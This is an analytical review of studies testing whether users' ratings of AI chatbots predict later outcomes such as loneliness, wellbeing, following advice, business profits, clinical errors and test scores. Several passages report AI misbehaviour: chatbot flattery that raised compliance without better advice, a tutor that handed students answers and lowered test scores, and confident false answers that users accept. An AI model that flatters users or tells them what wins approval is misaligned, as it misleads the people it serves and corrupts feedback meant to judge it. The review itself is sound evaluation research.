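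| Survey | Days of chatbot use a week | Loneliness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 3 |
| May | 4 | 4 |
| September | 2 | 6 |
| January | 1 | 3 |

Joan averages 2 days of use and a loneliness score of 4. Her use was above her average in May, but her loneliness didn't rise above its average until September. If many people show this order and few show the reverse, the model will estimate a positive b. But perhaps a close friend began to pull away from Joan in April. She turned to the chatbot within days but took all summer to feel the loss of the friendship fully. The friend's withdrawal, rather than the chatbot, would then have caused both changes.

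Surveys four months apart could also miss shorter effects, such as a fortnight of heavy use that makes someone lonelier for a month. And because the estimate relies on changes from each person's usual level, a man who talks to a chatbot six days a week and scores 7 for loneliness at every survey contributes almost nothing to it, although he is the kind of user people worry about.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long panel study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, found that chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later but did not predict less social connection. PsyPost reports that 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially in each survey, and that 979 of the 2,149 completed all four surveys. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect a chatbot to affect passing feelings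 of isolation more than a person's settled view of their social life. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once the results are known, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. After allowing for earlier wellbeing and later use, they found that none of these measures at the first survey directly predicted wellbeing at the second. They found small indirect links, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time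 with others in person.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey. Somebody who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to Character.AI instead, which would produce the same figures.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) is the only one of these panel studies whose early signal is close to approval. Hu surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness. They also tended to become more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The link with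 lower loneliness appeared among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends, but was not significant among those who had little. Feeling supported by a chatbot may therefore be a good sign mainly in people who need that support least. Hu used the simple kind of model, so part of the result could also reflect a general cheerfulness that makes some students feel supported by everyone.

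### Why the results differ

| Study | Early signal | Comparison | Follow-up window | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings after each conversation | Colder version of the chatbot | 4 weeks | No difference in health scores |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Belief that the chatbot helped; seeing it as human-like | Word games | 3 weeks | No detectable difference in loneliness |
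| Cachia and colleagues | Self-reported use | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Slightly less loneliness, better mood |
| Li and colleagues | None; compared assigned groups | Journal or another student | 2 weeks | No better than a journal |
| Folk and Dunn | Frequency of social use | No assigned group | 4 months between surveys | More isolation on one measure of two |
| Zhang and colleagues | Intensity, companionship, confiding | No assigned group | About 12 months | No direct link with wellbeing |
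| Hu | Feeling supported | No assigned group | 8 weeks between surveys | Less loneliness, more social anxiety |

Much of the difference between these results comes from what each chatbot was compared with. Flourish looked beneficial compared with a waiting list, while Replika and Sam showed no clear advantage over word games and a journal. Ten minutes a day of almost any pleasant, regular activity may do people some good, which would look like an effect of the chatbot in a comparison with a waiting list. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared styles of chatbot with each other, so they could have found no difference whether chatbots in general were helpful or harmful.

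A chatbot's purpose probably matters less than its makers hope, since Sam was designed to be supportive, just as Sunnie was. Flourish differs in prompting people to do things, often with others. That might explain the gain in belonging, but Cachia and colleagues tested the app as a whole, so they cannot say which part worked.

Assigned use also differs from chosen use. The trials assigned a few minutes of chatbot use a day to people who mostly had not asked for it. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, only 4% already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support, so we can learn little about those users from an average over everyone. The Character.AI panel did include people who had chosen their companion, but these people differ from non-users in ways no questionnaire fully captures. Researchers could avoid this problem by paying a random half of regular users to stop for a month and comparing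 them with the half who carried on. They could also check whether the people who had rated their conversations most highly tended to miss the chatbot or feel better without it.

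## Personal advice followed up after days or weeks

Many people use a chatbot more for help with a particular problem than for company. Much of the benefit of advice depends on the user acting on it, so there is an extra step between the rating and the result. The woman who liked the draft message to her estranged friend might never have sent it, or might have sent it and made things worse. Researchers therefore need to find out whether people followed the advice and whether it helped.

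### The UK advice trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked both questions in a randomised controlled trial. They recruited 2,302 UK adults online in July 2025, a sample that broadly matched the census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

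In eight of the conditions, the chatbot discussed the participant's chosen problem. These covered every combination of three settings in its instructions:

- **Safety:** guidance based on psychological therapies, or only minimal guidance.
- **Actionability:** specific, concrete steps, or general advice.
- **Personalisation:** access to the participant's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, or no access.

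The ninth condition was a control, in which 256 participants talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Like the other participants, they had first chosen a problem and answered questions about it, so the groups differed only in the conversation.

Right after the conversation, participants rated it, repeated questionnaires on mood and wellbeing, and said whether they intended to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of them (about 95%) answered again, in a session for which the researchers had raised the pay to £18 an hour. Because so few dropped out, and there was no sign that dropout differed between conditions, attrition is a much smaller worry here than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

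At follow-up, 75.6% of participants in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of controls, who had talked with GPT-4o about hobbies. Controls had advice to follow because GPT-4o makes suggestions even when users don't bring it a problem. It gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in the hobby conversations and more than twice as many in the other conditions. Someone who receives more suggestions has more chances to follow one, so the 16-point gap does not show that people take personal advice more seriously than hobby tips.

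Both percentages are self-reported, so the true shares could be lower. A participant who went for one short walk after a long conversation about fitness could honestly say yes. Luettgau and colleagues also give rates by topic of 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the topic rates and the overall rate probably count different people.

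Of the three settings, only personalisation made a clear difference, raising the rate at which people followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but even for the most severe ones the rate was 62%. It was also no lower for high-stakes advice, meaning advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming to carry out. Luettgau and colleagues find this troubling, because users do not seem to grow more cautious when they have more to lose. But following high-stakes advice can be the right choice, as when a chatbot tells a man with a worrying lump to see his doctor. The rate does not show how good the high-stakes advice was, so it cannot show whether users were too trusting.

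### First-day ratings and later behaviour

The trial linked each participant's ratings to what the same person reported weeks later, which the comparisons between groups in Kirk and colleagues' companion trial did not do. The model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a participant followed the advice, and each x is something measured on the first day. Six of these were the participant's ratings of how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to the participant and to other people, and whether the participant intended to follow it. The other two were the chatbot's sycophancy and the participant's engagement, which the researchers measured from the transcripts, mostly with a language model.

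Intention was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.66 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81). A participant who rated it one point higher had nearly twice the odds of following the advice, which would raise an average chance of about 76% to about 86%. Surprise had a coefficient of 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22), so one extra point would raise the same 76% chance to about 78%. The intervals for perceived value, safety and concreteness all included zero.

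Perceived value may still predict, on its own, whether people follow advice. People who find advice valuable usually intend to follow it, so their stated intention already contains much of the information in their value rating. The joint model in effect compares people with the same intention, and among them, those who valued the advice more were not detectably more likely to act on it. The model doesn't show how well perceived value predicts following by itself, which is what a developer who collects only thumbs-up ratings would want to know.

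The six ratings predicted whether participants followed the advice much better than sycophancy and engagement did, and adding those two measures to the ratings did not improve the prediction. In an exploratory analysis that split sycophancy into its parts, participants were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. If flattery causes this, a developer could increase both approval and compliance without improving the advice. The evidence is thin, however, and the printed estimate for overall sycophancy (0.30) lies outside its interval (−0.05 to 0.13), so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

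Part of the link between intention and following may come from a wish to be consistent. Someone who said on the first day that she would follow the advice may later prefer to say that she did. Surprising advice may also be easier to remember, and people can only report following advice they remember. This analysis used the ratings to predict whether people followed the advice, not whether they were better off.

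### Wellbeing after two to three weeks

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining 90 questions about depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work, social life and mood into one score. The table shows differences in how much this score changed from its starting level. The units are roughly standard deviations between participants.

| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
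|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobby talk | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Followers minus others, personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers minus others, hobby talk | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The paper describes both a temporary boost in wellbeing and a temporary fall because it makes two different comparisons. The boost is relative to baseline, as scores rose after the conversation and were roughly back at their starting level by the follow-up. The fall is relative to the other group, with people who had discussed a problem scoring 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. If the hobby group had risen by 0.15 and the advice group by 0.06 (invented figures), both descriptions would be true. Luettgau and colleagues write at one point that talking about a problem made people feel worse, but the comparison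 shows only that they felt worse than they would have after talking about a hobby.

Random assignment supports conclusions only about differences between groups. This trial, like the OpenAI and MIT one, had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one raised scores. Scores might rise after any conversation because participants are relieved to be nearly finished.

By the follow-up, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared, and the interval rules out an advantage for personal advice of more than about 0.04. The two groups also gave similar answers to the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or became reliably worse. These rates did not differ detectably, but with only about 240 controls at follow-up, the trial could easily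 miss an increase of two percentage points.

The wellbeing score was broad and very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two measurements. A woman who repaired a friendship because of the advice might still answer the questions about sleep, work and physical symptoms as she had before. The trial is therefore good evidence that one conversation about a problem leaves people no happier in general than a chat about hobbies, but weaker evidence about whether the advice helped with the problem itself. For a troubled friendship, asking whether the friends were speaking again would have been a more sensitive test. For careers or health, a researcher could use outside records.

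### Why followers felt better

People who followed personal advice improved more than those who did not, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but this does not show that the advice worked. Among controls, those who followed advice about their hobbies also improved more than the rest, by 0.17. If solving personal problems explained the improvement, the gap should have been larger among people who received advice about those problems than among controls.

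A gap had also appeared straight after the conversation, before anyone could have followed the advice, so the people who would later follow it must already have differed from the rest. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants were readier to change their lives, which could have led them both to act on suggestions and to feel better. Others may have told the researchers what they thought the study expected, and so reported following the advice and feeling better whatever had happened.

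The comparison between the advice group and the controls also doesn't show whether following advice was useless or mildly useful. About 16 more people per 100 followed advice in the advice group than in the control group. Even if following advice raised wellbeing by 0.11, those extra people would raise the group's average by only about 0.02, well within the trial's margin of error. To test whether following advice helps, researchers could send reminders to a random half of the people who received it, then check whether that half followed more of the advice and felt better.

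At the follow-up, participants with a personalised chatbot had gained 0.05 more in wellbeing than those without (0.01 to 0.08), and they were also more likely to have followed the advice. But an extra 4 followers per 100 people, at 0.11 each, would account for less than 0.005 of that gain. Personalisation must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the conversation feel more attentive, or the result may be partly luck. People who had personalised conversations were still no better off than those who talked about hobbies.

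### Harmful replies removed before participants saw them

The chatbot in the trial was safer than ordinary GPT-4o because a second, smaller model checked every reply. The researchers had trained this model, Llama-3.1-8B, on more than 6,000 examples of advice graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. When it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o replaced the reply before the participant saw it. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies had been potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

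The trial therefore shows nothing about what happens to people who follow harmful advice. With only 22 people affected, it would have shown very little even without the filter. That count may be too low, because it leaves out harmful replies that the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate at telling clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but borderline advice is probably harder to catch. The experts often disagreed about how harmful an example was, and the researchers dropped the examples with the most disagreement.

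### A chatbot for people getting over a breakup

A smaller trial gave more encouraging results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested overit, a chatbot that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a single session of about 20 minutes, it asks the user about the breakup and looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then questions the evidence for that belief, helps the user consider other explanations and asks what has changed in their thinking.

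The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom either to use the chatbot or only to complete surveys in the app. Both groups began at about 36 on a distress questionnaire scored from 16 to 64.

| | Chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it, same day (0 to 10) | 7.92 | 5.80 |
| Empathy and support, same day (1 to 7) | 6.26 | 4.78 |
| Answered after 7 days | 79 of 121 | 92 of 133 |
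| Average fall in distress after 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 |
| Answered after about 36 days | 82 | 91 |
| Average fall in distress after about 36 days | 9.84 | 7.26 |

The chatbot's standardised advantage was 0.70 after a week and 0.26 after about 36 days. Menzel and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing by the spread in how much people changed. Dividing by the spread of distress scores at the start would give an advantage of about 0.5 after a week, which is still large for one conversation.

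In this trial, the group that gave higher ratings also had less distress later, but this is weak evidence that ratings predict recovery. The control group rated an app that contained only questionnaires, so its lower empathy ratings are unsurprising. Menzel and colleagues also report no link between a person's rating and that person's later distress.

One other immediate answer was linked to later distress. After the session, 62% of the chatbot group said they had experienced a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. Within the same condition, distress fell about 4 points more over the following week among people who reported an insight than among those who did not. Someone who has just had an insight will probably rate the conversation well, but reporting an insight is not the same as approving of the conversation. People who were already recovering may also have found it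 easier to see the breakup differently.

The results differ from the UK trial's largely because of the comparison group. Completing surveys about a breakup is less pleasant than a friendly chat about hobbies, and only the participants who used overit saw a "breakup recovery score". The outcome was also more specific, because the questionnaire measured the distress that the chatbot was meant to relieve. The UK researchers might have found a benefit if they had asked participants how much their chosen problem still troubled them.

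About a third of participants did not answer after a week (34.7% of the chatbot group and 30.8% of the other group). The rates are similar, but people may have left the two groups for different reasons. If those who disliked the conversation or got nothing from it were less likely to return, the measured benefit is too large.

The gap narrowed after the first week mainly because the control group kept improving. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how much people eventually recovered. A month of reduced distress would still be worth 20 minutes. But the breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third of participants were in a new relationship, so the result may not apply to people whose breakup is recent.

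The chatbot was instructed to challenge users' beliefs, which made some participants uncomfortable, but most still rated it highly. A chatbot can evidently win people's approval without agreeing with everything they say. The trial did not include a flattering version, which might have scored higher still.

### Regret after five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when people return for more advice. They asked participants to discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. One could draw on earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the participant had completed beforehand, and the third had no information about the participant. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session,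 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

Participants rated the chatbot after every session. Their ratings of its usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day on a five-point scale, and they also became more willing to act on its advice. Personalisation made little difference to how useful people found it. On the first day, people with either personalised version were 0.34 to 0.39 points less willing to act on the advice, on a seven-point scale. The version with a memory had nothing stored yet, so the researchers suspect that its different instructions caused this.

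The ratings may have risen partly because the topics changed. The first task was to describe an ideal relationship, and the fifth was to plan a difficult conversation. If everyone did the tasks in that order, they may have found the chatbot more useful by the end because they had a more practical problem to discuss.

The study measured regret only once, after the final session, using three statements about whether participants were right to share information about themselves. Compared with the version that had no information about them, regret was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the survey-based version and 0.08 higher with the memory-based one. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet a caption in the paper says that survey-based personalisation "may increase" regret. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 0.30 or more, so it could have missed a small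 effect.

This regret differs from the kind Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations, where users regretted sending a message. A person can be glad to have confided in a chatbot and still wish she had ignored its advice. The study also measured regret only minutes after the last conversation and four days after the first, which left little time for anything to go wrong.

Akbulut and colleagues directly observed whether people followed advice in one task. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of its 20 suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants believed that they would earn 10 cents for each valid use and lose a $2 bonus if any were invalid. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The task is artificial,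 but the researchers could see which suggestions people followed and knew whether they were good, whereas the UK trial relied on what participants reported.

The study measured no later outcome of this kind for the relationship advice. Participants planned a difficult conversation in their fifth session and took the last survey before they had a chance to hold it.

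## Advice checked against business, medical and exam results

People who believe a chatbot helped them may report better wellbeing on a questionnaire simply because they believe it. Profits, medical errors and exam marks depend less on such beliefs, and researchers have used them to test AI assistance in small businesses, primary care and school mathematics. In the business and medical studies, researchers also asked people what they thought of the help or the care, but the main analyses compare groups and don't match each person's opinion with that person's result.

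### A business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either an AI business adviser or standard business guides. The median entrepreneur was 26 and had been in business for a year. Entrepreneurs sent questions over WhatsApp to the adviser, which ran on GPT-4 and answered each one with three to five practical suggestions.

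The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97% of the owners completed all four later surveys. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index. The table gives the effect of access to the adviser in standard deviations, with the owners split, as planned, by their performance before the trial.

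| Owners | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

This is a fall of nearly 10% in revenue or profits for the weaker half and a rise of about 15% for the stronger half. The evidence for the fall is better than the evidence for the rise, whose interval includes zero.

The 2024 version attributed the split to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. Access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage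 points among weaker owners but not among stronger ones. The newer explanation is plausible because a shopkeeper with thin margins can easily lose money on discounts, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

If that is right, a rating of the answer would be a poor guide to profits. Two owners might both like a list of five suggestions, but one might then add a product that sells while the other cuts her prices. The number of messages owners sent would not have revealed the problem either, since among those who asked the adviser anything, the weaker half sent 18.7 on average and the stronger half 15.5.

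The surveys asked owners to rate the advice they had received in the past 30 days from all sources, including friends and suppliers. Otis and colleagues combined this rating with an answer about how easy advice was to get into one index, and found no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.09, or 0.30 after correcting for the seven indices they tested). This comparison of group averages doesn't show whether owners who rated their advice highly earned more later.

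One conversation in the appendix includes both a user's opinion of the advice and a later result. The owner of a fast-food joint replied "Good insight" to the adviser and promised to report back. The owner later wrote that returns from a new special menu were "quite fair". The owner also doubted whether customers' feedback was reliable, since some of them were only passing through.

The owners reported their own revenue and profits, and those who were grateful for the help might have overstated them. The other group received business guides partly so that both groups would have something to be grateful for. People rarely read such guides, so the two groups were probably not equally grateful, but gratitude could hardly explain why weaker owners with the adviser reported lower earnings.

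### A second opinion for clinicians

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

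*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The researchers asked 108 physicians to review the records of 5,666 visits without telling them about the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. But the reviewers saw only the records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Reviewers of the same record also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

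Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. At the end, 36 of the 57 clinicians answered a survey. All 36 said the tool had improved the care they gave, and three-quarters of them said the improvement was substantial.

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). About 61% of patients did not respond, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

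The clinicians' opinions agree with the reviewers' findings on average, but the main results don't link the two. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the clinicians who reported a substantial improvement were the ones who made fewer errors. The thumbs ratings are easier to link to the reviewers' findings because each belongs to a particular response in a particular visit.

In Korom and colleagues' study, reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last alert about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The same analysis using clinicians' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have tested whether their approval predicted good care.

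Korom and colleagues also compared reviewers' judgements with what patients did next. Among patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients go elsewhere when they feel they did not get the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed it. For example, a patient with a cold may be content to leave with an antibiotic. However, the patients given inappropriate medicines may also have had milder illnesses, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. The result is still a reason for caution about using patients' later behaviour to measure how well a clinician treated them.

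### What averages leave open

Suppose 100 people use a new assistant, of whom 80 approve and 60 do well. Another 100 use the old version, of whom 70 approve and 50 do well. The better-liked version has the better results, and it is tempting to conclude that people who approve tend to do well. But the totals for the new assistant fit any of these invented cases:

| Case | Approving users who do well | Other users who do well |
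|---|---|---|
| Approval goes with success | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Approval is unrelated to success | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Approval goes with failure | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

In general, if a is the share of people who approve and b the share who do well, the share who do both can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(approve and do well) ≤ min(a, b).

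Here the range is 40% to 60%. To find the actual figure, a researcher has to know which of the people who approved did well. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a link at the individual level from group averages alone.

By the same arithmetic, Penda could learn little from a thumbs-up. The reported reductions imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits by clinicians with the tool. Assuming that each rated response came from a different visit and that these visits were typical, the share of thumbs-up visits with an error would be between 47%, if every thumbs-down fell on a visit with an error, and 52%, if none did. Both figures are close to the overall rate because almost every rated response got a thumbs-up. The rare thumbs-down could be much more informative. A clinician might also reasonably approve of an alert that correctly points out a mistake,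 even if the mistake stays in the record.

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant can find out whether the better-liked one produces better results by comparing their average ratings and results in a randomised trial. But with another pair of versions, the better-liked one might produce worse results, so one such trial does not show that approval can reliably stand in for results.

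Matching each person's opinion with their own results, as the UK advice trial did, does not show what caused the results either. A careful clinician might rate the alerts highly and make few errors, but would have made few without the alerts.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

Penda's clinics later took part in a trial whose main measure was patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

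Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then judged whether each reported problem counted as treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion collected | Clinicians' ratings of the tool | Patients' satisfaction with the visit |
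| Later result | Not feeling better after 8 days | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| With the tool | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Without it | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Patients without a later result | About 61% | About 1% |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because patients were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the other patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

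As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool and were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Better decisions may not noticeably improve recovery within two weeks, because many illnesses seen in clinics clear up whatever the clinician does.

On the day of the visit, 826 patients answered questions about their satisfaction. The median score was 4 in both groups, and the odds of high satisfaction were almost identical. Patients never saw AI Consult and didn't know whether their clinician had it, so they were rating the visit, not the AI. The published results again compare the groups and don't link each patient's satisfaction to their recovery. That link would have been possible to test but not very informative, because at a failure rate of about 2%, only around 17 of the 826 patients would have had a treatment failure.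 If the researchers had asked every patient about satisfaction, they would have had 196 failures to work with.

The trial also gives a reason not to assume that people follow advice they approve of. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. Clinicians in the earlier study rated different responses, but even excellent advice will have a limited effect on patients if clinicians act fully on only a fifth of serious alerts.

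Clinicians can be right about a tool's effect on a particular patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sign on any other day. Her opinion and the diagnosis concern the same child, and the diagnosis does not depend on what she thinks of the tool. But nobody can know what she would have done without it, and a reporter is more likely to hear about this visit than about one where an alert wasted time.

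### Practice with a chatbot and a test without it

A school test can quickly show whether help has left someone more capable. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-4 tutors at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

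Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the control group:

| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
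|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

A developer who judged these tutors by practice scores would have preferred either to a textbook. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it without learning to find them. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but the very large gain its students made in practice did not carry over to the test.

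Practice scores measure students' performance, not their opinions of the tutors, so these results do not show whether students who felt they were learning did better on the test.

These are also comparisons of averages, so they neither establish nor rule out a link between the two measures among individuals. Suppose three students who used GPT Base score 50, 70 and 90 in practice and 40, 60 and 80 on the test. Their average falls by ten points, but their practice scores predict their order on the test exactly.

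## Factual answers checked after users rated them

The trials in business, medicine and schools mostly did not show whether the people who approved of the help were the ones it helped. Ratings of factual claims are easier to check. If a user gives a thumbs-up to the statement that a museum is closed on Mondays, a researcher can look up the opening hours.

### Finding out whether a rated answer was true

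The most direct method is to compare each rated answer with a reference, such as an official record or an expert's judgement, preferably without knowing how the user rated it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small check of this kind. Of 50 conversations, 12 had a response with factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the check shows that users judge accuracy in very different ways. One, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it invented something, while another dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. References can also be wrong, since some of the errors were "zombie statistics" that even reputable sources repeat.

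The date of the check also matters. Suppose the chatbot said in March that the museum was closed on Mondays, and the museum began opening on Mondays in June. The answer was true when the user approved it, but a checker who relied on July's opening hours would wrongly count it as an error the user had missed. If the museum had instead changed its hours in January, and the chatbot repeated what it had learned in training the year before, the answer was already false in March. To tell these cases apart, the checker needs the date of the answer and a reference that shows what was true then.

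Nobody can check a prediction until the event. If a chatbot gives a football team an 80% chance of promotion and the team fails, the prediction may still have been reasonable, so a researcher needs to score many predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the 80% prediction scores 0.04 if the team goes up and 0.64 if it fails. The researcher could then compare the average score of predictions that users approved with the average of the rest. Users might favour overconfident predictions because a 99% prediction sounds more useful than an 80% one, but it scores 0.98 when it is wrong. The studies discussed below don't test this, because they concern answers that people could have checked when they judged them.

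A developer can also wait for users to report later that an answer was wrong. This takes the developer little work because the users do the checking, but it counts only the errors they discover and report.

### Errors that satisfied users do not discover

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false. Users approve 80% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones. Users who approved a false answer later discover the error 10% of the time. Those who didn't approve one discover the error 40% of the time, perhaps because people who doubt an answer are more likely to look it up.

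| | Approved answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 790 | 210 |
| False | 70 (8.9%) | 30 (14.3%) |
| Errors that users discover | 7 | 12 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.9% | 5.7% |

An answer without approval is really about 1.6 times as likely to be false as an approved one. In the developer's records it looks 6.4 times as likely, so approval seems far more informative than it is. The recorded rate for each group is

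P(false | rating) × P(discovered | false, rating).

The second factor is four times as large for users who did not approve, so the recorded ratio is four times the true one. The records also omit 81 of the 100 errors, and 63 of those 81 are in answers that users liked.

The bias could run the other way. People who approve of an answer may be more likely to act on it and so discover that it is wrong, for example by arriving at a museum that is closed. If the two discovery rates were swapped, the recorded error rates would be 3.5% for approved answers and 1.4% for the others, so approved answers would appear less accurate. A developer who doesn't know the discovery rates can't tell which way the records are biased.

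There is little direct evidence on those rates. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* Most said they verify AI answers at least some of the time, but people may overstate how often they check. The Claude study found that users who came away with a false belief still tended to rate the conversation well, which suggests that many satisfied users never learn of the error.

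Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these failures were "confidence traps", in which the chatbot gives a wrong answer confidently and the user accepts it, but others were misunderstandings or incomplete help.

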